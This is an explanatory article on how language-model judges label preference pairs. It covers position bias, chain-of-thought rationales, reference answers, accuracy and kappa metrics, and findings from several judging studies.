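# Chain-of-thought reasoning and reference answers in prompts for language-model preference judges

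## How a language model labels a preference pair

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually from another language model. Most commonly, the judge receives a preference pair, which is one prompt with two candidate responses, and gives a verdict on which response is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank and train models. Prompting the judge to write chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, which is intermediate text before its final output, may make verdicts more accurate. So may including a reference answer in the prompt for the judge to compare with the candidates.

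### What the labels are for

Developers usually teach a pretrained model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with complete, good responses. They rarely stop there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives three reasons. Good demonstrations are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The next stage of training therefore uses comparisons. Each label marks one response to a prompt $x$ as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as not preferred ($y_l$).

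There are two ways to train on such labels. The older one fits a reward model, a network that gives any response a score $r(x, y)$, under the assumption that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It replaces $r$ with a multiple of the log-ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen earlier copy. In both methods, a wrong label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so the training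 step favours the worse response.

People can supply the labels, but they are slow and costly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since annotators of the summarization data in that study agreed with each other 73–77% of the time.

Language models now routinely label preference pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes building pairs for DPO training by scoring several responses to each prompt with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In *FinTrace* (2026), a study of financial tasks that require a model to call software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each model attempt with a reference solution, and only the pairs in which the reference won were used for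 training.

### One labelling call, and a second

One question in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chat models, is to find $f(2)$ given $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$. The answer is $32 - 18 - 14 = 0$. Suppose one model replies only "f(2) = 0". Another writes a polished solution, with a heading for each step and a courteous closing sentence that repeats the result, but it miscalculates $2^3$ as 6 and gets $24 - 18 - 14 = -8$.

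A labelling call gives the judge instructions, the user's question, response A and response B. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a default prompt that instructs the judge to be impartial, lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and warns against favouring a response for its position, its length or its author's name. The judge must finish with a letter in double square brackets (A, B, or C for a tie), which a script finds and stores. Lee and colleagues instead took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token and normalized them. This gives a distribution such as 0.6 against 0.4, which records how close the judgment was.

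One call per pair is not enough, because many judges favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this position bias on pairs of very similar answers, both sampled from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2%, and Claude-v1 on 23.8%; Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases. GPT-4's consistency ranged from 36% on the humanities to 86% on mathematics and coding. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a judge that wrongly prefers the −8 solution for its neat layout in both orders still counts as consistent.

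The usual remedy for position bias is to call the judge again with the responses swapped and combine the two verdicts by a rule. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, the correct terse one or the polished one, Zheng and colleagues would record a tie. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, a benchmark of pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, would mark the judge wrong, though they accept a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other. Lee and colleagues would average the two distributions. If the terse answer gets 0.7 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.55, a weak label for the correct response, and they train their reward model directly on that soft label. *FinTrace* instead makes a single call with the responses in random order, so position bias still distorts individual labels but cancels out on average.

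The rule also changes the score expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues compare their results with a random-guessing baseline of 50%, but that baseline fits only a judge that guesses once per pair and picks the same response in both orders. A judge that guesses independently on each call gets both orders right a quarter of the time, and one that always picks the first response shown never does. The small model Mistral-7B, prompted for a verdict only, chose the first response shown (A) in 624 of 700 calls and scored 7.43%.

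In pointwise judging, unlike the pairwise judging described so far, the judge scores one response at a time and the developer then compares the scores. There is no order to swap, and the number of calls grows with the number of responses instead of the number of pairs. But Zheng and colleagues note that separate scores can miss subtle differences between two responses and may shift if the judge model changes. Ties are also common. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate responses from 0 to 9, and it gave both responses in a pair the same score in 41–62% of cases, depending on the subset. GPT-4 did about as well with ratings as with direct comparison.

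### Four versions of the prompt

The instructions can change while the question, the two responses and the swap stay the same. The table gives four versions of the instructions in simplified wording, each with text a judge might produce for the $f(2)$ pair when the terse answer is A.

| Version | What the prompt asks for | What the judge might write |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Reply "A" or "B". Do not explain. | B |
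| Explain, then decide | Compare the answers briefly, then give a verdict. | A gives only a number. B sets out each step clearly. Verdict: B |
| Solve, then decide | Work out the question yourself, compare both answers with your result, then give a verdict. | 4 · 8 − 9 · 2 − 14 = 0. A agrees and B does not. Verdict: A |
| Compare with a reference | Here is a reference answer: f(2) = 0. Check both answers against it, then give a verdict. | The reference is 0. A matches it and B has −8. Verdict: A |

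A judge asked only to explain may well recompute $2^3$ and catch the error, but the instruction doesn't require it to. The solve-first version requires the calculation, but the judge may get it wrong. With a reference, the judge needs only to compare, and its verdict is as reliable as the reference. "Reasoning" can therefore mean explaining a comparison, solving the task or checking against a given answer, and a judge can fail at one without failing at the others.

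References come from people, from a dataset's answer key, or from the judge model itself. Zheng and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tried self-generated references, for which the model answers the question in a separate call before it sees any candidates. In solve-first judging, the model also writes its own answer first, but it does so in the same call as the judgment, with both candidates in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 copying a candidate's mistake into its own solution under this setup. The prompt of Arena-Hard, a public model ranking, also has the judge write its own answer before it assesses the candidates. Tan and colleagues call that answer a reference, although the candidates are already in the prompt.

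The rationale, the text in which the judge explains its comparison, also has to come before the verdict to affect it, because a language model writes from left to right. JudgeLM, a family of models fine-tuned for judging, writes two scores first and explains them afterwards. Tan and colleagues needed only the scores, so they cut off its output after 16 tokens.

The terms "default" and "CoT" describe different judge prompts in different papers. Under MT-Bench's default pairwise prompt, the judge must begin by comparing the responses and "provide a short explanation". Its default pointwise prompt, which *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses for grading in its own experiments, also requires an explanation. Zheng and colleagues use "chain-of-thought" for the solve-first version. Lee and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues start from a verdict-only prompt and add an explanation. In *Judging Against the Reference*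 (2026), which concerns the grading of factual answers, the CoT prompt adds a reasoning trace where the judge already has a reference.

| Study | Comparison prompt | Prompt labelled "CoT" |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Short explanation, then verdict | Own solution, then comparison and verdict |
| Zeng and colleagues | Verdict only | Brief explanation, then verdict |
| Lee and colleagues | Verdict only, read from probabilities | Explanation in a first call, verdict probabilities in a second |
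| *Judging Against the Reference* | Verdict based on a supplied reference | Reasoning trace, then verdict, with the reference still supplied |

So a gain from "CoT" is evidence about solving in the first row and about explaining in the second, and averaging the two would be a mistake. Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing explanation with a "short" version of their default prompt, which omits the request for an explanation. With it, consistency between the two orders fell from 65.0% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 46.2% to 38.8% for GPT-3.5. But the short version also omits the warning about position, and the test measured only consistency, so it is weak evidence on whether explaining helps.

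The term "baseline" also needs careful reading. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it means a prompt with only the user's instruction and the two responses. A reasoning model, which is trained to produce long reasoning before it answers, may reason at length even under a verdict-only prompt, in which case the four versions differ less than their wording suggests.

### Label accuracy and Cohen's kappa

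To find out which version works best, researchers need pairs with a gold label, the label that counts as correct in the test. Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches it. Lee and colleagues write it as

$$z_{acc} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{judge's choice on pair } i = \text{gold label of pair } i\big]$$

where $D$ is the number of pairs and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (In their notation the judge's choice is the response with the higher probability.) A judge that matches the gold label on 80 of 100 pairs has a label accuracy of 80%.

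Some of those matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge output A and B at the same overall rates but without regard to the pair. Suppose A is the gold label on 50 of 100 pairs and the judge also outputs A 50 times. Then $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and 80% accuracy gives $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. If the data file instead stores the better response first in 90 of the 100 pairs, a judge that always outputs A reaches 90% accuracy, but $p_e$ is also 0.9 and kappa is 0.

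If the gold labels split evenly between A and B and ties are not allowed, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it adds no information. Kappa is more useful when ties are allowed or the labels are uneven. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, let its LLM judges choose A, B or a tie, and reports about 73% raw agreement among them and a mean kappa of about 0.47.

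Including ties can greatly change the measured agreement rate. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 66% of votes when Zheng and colleagues included ties and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, and on 85% when they counted only non-tied votes. Chance agreement is 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. It is easy to overlook this difference when comparing papers. MT-Bench's human raters agreed with each other on 63% of votes with ties included and 81% without them. Zeng and colleagues cite the 63% as a sign of how subjective such labels are, but they compare it with a random baseline of 50% when the baseline with ties is 33%.

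### Two kinds of gold label

A gold label can record either which response people preferred or which response is correct. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two as preference-labelled and benchmark-labelled data, and points out that a response with the right final answer may still be harder to read than the other response. Our "f(2) = 0" is a mild case of this because it is so terse.

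Tan and colleagues built *JudgeBench* on correctness labels because they distrust annotators' preferences on hard questions. They argue that annotators under time pressure may reward the response that sounds more plausible or is longer. They propose that a judge should put following the instruction first and correctness second, and consider style only when both responses pass on the other two. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each of a set of difficult questions, checked them against the answer key, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs. Because one model wrote both, the correct and incorrect answers have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens), whereas the two responses in the $f(2)$ pair clearly differ in length.

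Correctness labels also exist outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues assembled LLMBar, 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not, and their expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct response is a single sentence stating that there was an independence referendum, while the incorrect one is a fluent paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and the independence movement that never mentions the referendum.

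The two kinds of label can favor opposite traits. Cao and colleagues found that more verbose responses tend to be preferred in Nectar, a preference dataset, but tend to lose in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels record correctness. They also took 21 judges' comparisons of responses on single attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and reweighted the attributes to fit each dataset's labels without changing the comparisons themselves. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Part of a judge's apparent error is therefore a mismatch between how it weights the attributes and how whoever made the labels weighted them.

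Whether a prompt "improves accuracy" depends on what the gold label records. A judge that solves for $f(2)$ and finds 0 will switch to the terse response. The switch raises its score if the gold label records correctness, but counts as a new error if the label came from a hurried rater who liked the worked solution. That error is less likely on some MT-Bench questions, including mathematics questions, because raters could look at a reference solution. Another MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. A judge that writes its own post first still has no result to check the two responses against.

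## Reasoning before the verdict on general preference pairs

A judge that compares two summaries of a forum post, or two replies to a request for advice, can explain its choice but has no problem to solve. Tests have given conflicting results on whether explaining the choice first makes the labels more accurate. Lee and colleagues found that it raised agreement with human preferences by about one percentage point. GPT-4's accuracy fell by more than three points on pairs built to mislead judges. The accuracy of small models has fallen by ten points or risen by more than forty, depending on how the prompt asks for the verdict.

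### Small gains on human preferences

Lee and colleagues labelled pairs with PaLM 2 L, the largest version of a Google model from 2023, and collected the rationale and the verdict in separate calls. The first prompt contains the instructions, the source text and the two candidates. For summaries, it ends with an instruction to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to explain which summary is better. The model's rationale averages only 61 tokens. The second prompt repeats the first, adds the rationale and ends with "Preferred Summary=", and the label comes from the next-token probabilities as usual. Each pair is judged in both orders to reduce position bias, so each label takes four calls instead of two.

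They compared the labels with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For summaries, they kept only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. They combined explanations with two sets of instructions. In the base version, they simply asked which response is better, while the detailed version resembles guidelines for human annotators and defines each criterion. Some prompts also included worked examples.

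| Instructions | Explanation first? | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base | Yes | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | No | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | Yes | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | No | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, two examples | Yes | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

With the base instructions, an explanation raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks. With the detailed instructions, it added 0.6 points on summaries, 0.2 on helpfulness and nothing on harmlessness. On summaries, the detailed instructions alone did almost as well as the explanation alone, so perhaps both work by directing the judge to the same criteria. This doesn't explain the results on helpfulness, where the detailed instructions alone did not help. With two worked examples in the prompt, an explanation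 lowered accuracy on harmlessness by 2.4 points. The best harmlessness result, 72.1%, came from the base instructions with two examples and no explanation.

These differences are small compared with the sampling error, since each percentage has a standard error of about 0.7 to 0.9 points on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. The judge labelled the same pairs under both prompts, which makes the comparison more precise than those standard errors suggest, but Lee and colleagues report no significance test. Three similar gains under the base instructions are fair evidence of an effect of about one point.

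Lee and colleagues also tried self-consistency, sampling several rationales for the same pair and averaging the resulting distributions, in the hope that the flaws of individual rationales would cancel out. Accuracy on summaries fell from 78.0% with a single rationale, written by always taking the most probable next token, to 76.2% with sixteen rationales sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which adds a little randomness. It kept falling as the temperature rose, to 72.8% at 1.0. All the sixteen-sample settings did worse than the same instructions with no rationale (77.4%). Four samples gave nearly the same results as sixteen, so taking more would probably not have helped. They suggest that random sampling produces poorer rationales. In one of their examples, the judge credits the wrong summary with mentioning that two kittens have a parasite called Giardia.

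A small gain in label accuracy may still matter in training. Lee and colleagues trained one summarization model on labels from the base prompt (76.1% accurate) and another on labels from the detailed prompt with an explanation (78.0%). Human evaluators preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. But the second prompt had new instructions as well as an explanation, and the instructions account for 1.3 of the 1.9 points. The more accurate labels also produced a reward model that agreed less often with new human preferences (74.2% of the time, against 77.9% for the one trained on base-prompt labels). With only two trained models to compare, the experiment is weak evidence that explanations improve training.

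### Losses when the worse response looks better

LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, contains 100 pairs from existing preference datasets and 319 adversarial pairs. To make the largest adversarial subset, they matched each instruction with a related but different one from the same dataset. The correct response is a weak model's answer to the original instruction. The incorrect response is a stronger model's or a person's answer to the related instruction, so it often reads better but answers the wrong question. They then discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand.

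GPT-4 averaged 77.2% accuracy with a verdict-only prompt. Adding explicit rules, such as putting precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, raised this to 83.7%. Asking for a brief explanation as well as the rules lowered it to 80.2%. Almost all of the loss came from the adversarial pairs, where accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%, compared with a drop from 95.5% to 94.5% on the natural pairs. A self-generated reference raised the overall average to 85.2%.

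The table gives the averages for six judges, all with the rules in the prompt. The figures in brackets are the share of pairs on which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Verdict only | Explanation, then verdict | Self-generated reference, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.7% (91.8%) | 80.2% (88.3%) | 85.2% (89.8%) |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 68.8% (73.7%) | 58.7% (44.4%) | 70.1% (72.7%) |
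| Falcon-180B | 55.9% (41.0%) | 51.7% (12.0%) | 54.4% (29.2%) |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 49.2% (56.1%) | 45.5% (51.7%) | 51.0% (45.1%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.8% (73.4%) | 46.3% (53.8%) | 48.5% (62.3%) |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 40.8% (63.3%) | 41.3% (55.2%) | 41.6% (59.9%) |

Zeng and colleagues report that the written reasoning often favoured the superficially better response more strongly than a bare verdict did. The bracketed figures suggest that this explains GPT-4's loss better than PaLM 2's. They scored each order separately and averaged, so a judge whose verdict follows position gets half a point for the pair. If $a$ is the share of pairs with consistent verdicts and $q$ is the accuracy on those pairs, then

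$$\text{accuracy} = a\,q + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

For GPT-4, $q$ falls from 86.7% to 84.2%, which accounts for most of the loss. After writing an explanation first, GPT-4 more often chose the wrong response in both orders. For PaLM 2, $q$ falls from 75.5% to 69.6%, but about three quarters of the ten-point loss comes from a sharp drop in consistency, because writing an explanation first mostly made PaLM 2 choose by position.

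The self-generated reference helped every judge except Falcon, but only by 0.8 to 2.7 points. With a reference and no explanation, the judge has something to compare the candidates with and hasn't argued for either of them. References from a stronger model may help more. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for rating, averaged 51.7% on its own and 62.5% with references from GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues also had the judge write up to three questions that a good response to the instruction should satisfy, again without seeing the candidates. GPT-4 scored 84.2% with these questions and 85.4% with both the questions and a reference. Text that GPT-4 wrote before seeing the candidates therefore helped slightly, but text it wrote about them hurt.

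### How an explanation narrows the judgment distribution

Writing an explanation before the verdict can also lower accuracy when the judge has no bias towards polished responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, argue that a judge loses much of its initial uncertainty once it has written one line of argument, an effect they call sharpening. Sharpening can be useful in numerical reasoning, where one answer is right. But when a judge compares two similar responses, the lost uncertainty may have included a slight preference for the better one.

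Whether this matters depends on the readout, meaning how the developer turns the judge's output into a score or verdict. A mode readout takes the most probable score, which is what a script gets when it reads the judge's text. A mean readout weights every possible score $k$ by its probability $p_k$:

$$\text{mean score} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

Suppose a judge scores two travel posts about Hawaii from 1 to 9, and readers slightly prefer post A. In a verdict-only call, the judge gives post A a 7 with probability 0.5, an 8 with 0.4 and a 9 with 0.1. It gives post B a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 7 with 0.6. The posts tie if each gets its most likely score, which is 7 for both. If each gets its mean score, A wins by 7.6 to 6.6.

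Suppose instead that the judge explains first and writes that each post is lively and well organized but a little generic. That description fits a 7. Post A gets a 7 with probability 0.98 and an 8 with 0.02, and post B gets a 7 with probability 0.97 and an 8 with 0.03. The mode readout still gives a tie. The means are 7.02 and 7.03, so B wins by 0.01, a difference that may depend on a word or two in the rationale.

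With a different rationale, the scores would have come out differently. The full uncertainty of a judge that explains first is an average over all the rationales $r$ it might write:

$$P(k) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(k \mid r)$$

A single rationale gives only one term of this sum. Self-consistency estimates the whole sum by sampling several rationales, so it should recover some of the lost information. But it lowered accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so either sharpening is not the only problem or the sampled rationales were bad enough to cancel the benefit.

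Wang and colleagues measured the sharpening directly on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o's scores for single responses had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale without an explanation and about 0.3 with one (0.103 and 0.039 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The distribution was narrower with an explanation in every combination of format and dataset they measured, for both GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.

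They then compared accuracy for four judges in three formats: scoring one response per call, scoring both in one call, and ranking, where the judge only states which response is better. The table covers one-response scoring and ranking, both with the mean readout. The MT-Bench figures use 1,132 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous.

| Judge | Format | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
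|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single scores | 87.4% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | Ranking | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single scores | 72.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ranking | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Single scores | 63.8% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Ranking | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Single scores | 64.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
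| Prometheus-2-7B | Ranking | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

Wang and colleagues compared prompts with and without an explanation in 40 cases across the two scoring formats, each case combining a judge, a format and either a RewardBench category or MT-Bench. With the mean readout, the prompt without an explanation did better in 30 of them. The benefit of dropping the explanation depended heavily on the readout, as the sharpening account predicts. In single-response scoring on RewardBench, dropping it raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean readout, but only 1.4 with the mode.

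Small judges that rank pairs are the exception, as all three did better with an explanation. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses at once is too demanding for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses in information. That can explain a fall to 50%, but 33.4% is well below chance, so Prometheus may also have misused the answer format. Having the judge score both responses in one call removed most of the problem. Prometheus then reached 80.9% on MT-Bench without an explanation, perhaps because the two scores act as a short intermediate step.

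Prompts that have a judge order six or seven responses at once show a similar pattern. GPT-4o matched human preferences on 86.8% of MT-Bench pairs when it wrote the ordered list directly, but on 83.7% when it first had to record a verdict on every pair. Those verdicts are symbols without reasons, so committing early to intermediate judgments may lower agreement even without a persuasive explanation.

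### Overconfident labels in training

A sharpened distribution matters even when the verdict is right, because some developers train on the judge's probabilities. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from MT-Bench, explaining before the verdict raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%, but also raised the mean squared error of its predictions from 0.101 to 0.136. Wang and colleagues compute that error against the average of the human votes on each pair, so a judge is penalized for being certain about a pair on which people disagree.

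Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes training a model with AI feedback on harmlessness, reports the same effect. The labelling model received a conversation, a principle and two responses, and reasoned after the prompt "Let's think step-by-step". The reasoning usually stated its choice, so the probabilities that followed repeated that choice and were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. The procedure of Lee and colleagues could have the same problem, since they also read the probabilities after a rationale that may name the winner.

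Anthropic addressed this by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained model's behaviour better and more robust. Under the reward-model formula from the previous section, a label of 0.98 pushes the two scores towards a gap of $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.9$. Clamping the label to 0.6 reduces that gap to $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. This limits the damage from confident mistakes, but it can't improve label accuracy, because it never changes which response wins. It also can't restore the lost information, because a close call of 0.65 and a near-certain 0.99 both become 0.6.

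Sharpening also makes averaging the two orders, the usual correction for position bias, less effective. In the example from the previous section, the correct response got 0.7 in one order and 0.4 in the other, averaging 0.55. If the judge writes an explanation first and its choice still depends on the order, the two figures might be 0.99 and 0.02, which average 0.505, practically a tie as a training label. Wang and colleagues found that explanations always increased the mean squared difference between the two orders, a measure that gives extra weight to large reversals.

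Even when the judge explains its choice before the verdict, averaging its verdict probabilities over the two response orders is much better than comparing the two written verdicts. In one test on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B answer A, B or a tie after an explanation. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. Averaging retains the strength of each preference, which was useful information when the two orders conflicted.

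### Consistency with newer judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models with SAGE, a suite that needs no gold labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict does not reverse when the answers are swapped. The other is the number of verdicts that would have to change for the six answers to form a consistent ranking, in which, for example, A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone in the hard set.

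The standard prompt asks for an explanation and then a verdict. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that forbids the explanation. On easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent across the two orders. Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistency rate rose from 22.1% to 36.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.2% to 8.2%. On hard pairs, seven judges became less consistent and six became more consistent. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rate rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9% and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.2% to 41.7%. Some of the changes are too small to mean anything, such as Qwen3-4B's move from 38.8% to 38.6%.

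Feng and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs and some stronger ones do not. GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on hard pairs, yet it improved without an explanation. The small Qwen3-4B barely changed, while the much larger Qwen3-30B got much worse. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also still reason before they answer, so the test removes less of their reasoning than it seems to.

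A prompt that makes a judge more consistent may not make it more accurate. In LLMBar, GPT-4's explanations led it to make the same mistake in both orders more often. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency on SAGE correlates strongly with error rates on LLMBar's adversarial pairs (0.80) and on RewardBench 2 (0.89), but these correlations compare different models, so they don't establish how changing one model's prompt affects its accuracy.

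Another SAGE experiment supports the idea that the timing of a judge's reasoning matters. The judge first wrote criteria for each question, then applied them to all 15 pairs of answers. This reduced the share of order-dependent verdicts on the hard set by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues infer that judges otherwise shift their standards from pair to pair. Debating the candidates did not help in the same way. When several copies of Qwen3-4B debated each pair before voting, the inconsistent share on the easy set was 33.4%, compared with 12.9% for a single copy that gave its verdict without explanation.

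### Whether the rationale comes first

A rationale written after the verdict cannot affect it, though it may help a person check the label. Wang and colleagues add that such a rationale depends on the verdict already written, so it does not reflect the judge's support for the other options.

However, asking for the rationale first doesn't guarantee that the reasons come before the verdict. In one example from Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 began its rationale with "Summary 2 is better" and only then gave reasons, including the false claim that the other summary described the author's girlfriend as a college graduate. The developer's script would treat this as reasoning before a verdict, although the verdict came in the first sentence.

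Lee and colleagues also used a worked example that rates each summary on four criteria before it names a winner, and PaLM 2 copied that format. On summaries, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 1.2 points with a worked example and by 0.6 points without one. On harmlessness, adding an explanation with one worked example lowered it by 1.6 points. Zeng and colleagues explicitly told their judges to reason before saying which response is better, and most of those judges became less accurate. Neither experiment changed only the order of the rationale and verdict, so the case for putting the rationale first rests more on how models generate text than on measured accuracy.

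### Why the results conflict

The choice of readout alone can reverse the result. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, adding an explanation raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with the mode readout but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% with the mean readout. A developer who stores only the written score would therefore conclude that explaining helps. Ties account for part of the difference. GPT-4o gave both responses the same written score on 17% of pairs without an explanation and 13% with one, and Wang and colleagues count a tie as half right. On the tied pairs from the prompt without an explanation, the mean readout still picked the right response 72% of the time.

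But Lee and colleagues read probabilities and found a gain, while Zeng and colleagues read text and found a loss, the opposite of what we would expect from their readouts. The type of pair explains more of the difference. The best evidence again comes from GPT-4o, this time ranking pairs with the mean readout. An explanation raised its accuracy by 1.4 points on MT-Bench, where the gold labels record what people preferred. It lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 79.4% to 76.6%, on a RewardBench category made up of difficult pairs from LLMBar and MT-Bench. Both differences are statistically significant, and the judge, prompt and readout were the same on both benchmarks.

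A likely reason is that a short explanation mostly discusses qualities that are easy to see in the text, such as detail, structure and tone. Human raters often reward those qualities too, so the explanation moves the verdict towards their preference. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the incorrect response was chosen to have those same qualities. This reason fits both the gains and the losses, but none of these studies tests it directly, for instance by measuring which qualities the rationales mention and how the verdicts change.

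The judge's strength is a less reliable guide to whether an explanation helps. Wang and colleagues recommend omitting the explanation and having large judges rank pairs and small ones score single responses, but they tried only one untuned prompt per format. Their small models needed an explanation to rank pairs, yet PaLM 2 and Falcon did worse with one on LLMBar, and the SAGE results don't follow model size either. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge on pairs like those it will label. If two prompts lead to different verdicts on 10% of pairs, it takes about 4,000 pairs with gold labels to distinguish a one-point difference in accuracy from chance.

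## Solving mathematics problems before judging them

When two solutions to a mathematics problem end in different numbers, at most one is right, and a judge that can solve the problem can check both against its own answer. It can't do this with summaries or travel posts. Solve-first judging and self-generated references both rely on this check, but they differ in whether the judge has the candidates in its prompt while it solves. This matters because judges often adopt a candidate's mistake, even on problems they solve correctly on their own.

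### Twenty judgments on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues tried both methods in 2023 on ten MT-Bench mathematics questions. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, two small open models, supplied the answers, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, for 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 marked an incorrect answer as correct.

| Prompt | GPT-4's own solution | Failures |
|---|---|---|
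| Default | Not required | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Solve-first | Written in the judging call, with both candidates in the prompt | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Self-generated reference | Written in a separate call, then added to the judging prompt | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The solve-first and reference prompts also limit the criteria to correctness and helpfulness, whereas the default prompt lists depth, creativity and level of detail as well. The experiment did not test a change in criteria alone, so some of the improvement over the default prompt may come from the narrower criteria.

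With only twenty judgments behind each of the three failure rates, their 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 46% to 88%, from 12% to 54% and from 3% to 38%. If all the judgments were independent, a difference as large as 14 failures against 6 would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as 6 against 3 about 45% of the time. But each question appears twice, so the judgments are not independent. If GPT-4 always failed in both orders or in neither, the first comparison would be 7 questions against 3 out of ten, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is fairly convincing, but the experiment can't establish that a separate solution works better than solve-first judging.

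A judge can also fail this test without giving a pair the wrong label. The two small models won only 7.5% and 18.0% of their mathematics comparisons, so in some pairs both answers were probably wrong. A judge that accepts one of two wrong answers has made a mistake, but it hasn't ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. The fall in the failure rate from 70% to 15% is therefore not equivalent to a 55-point gain in label accuracy.

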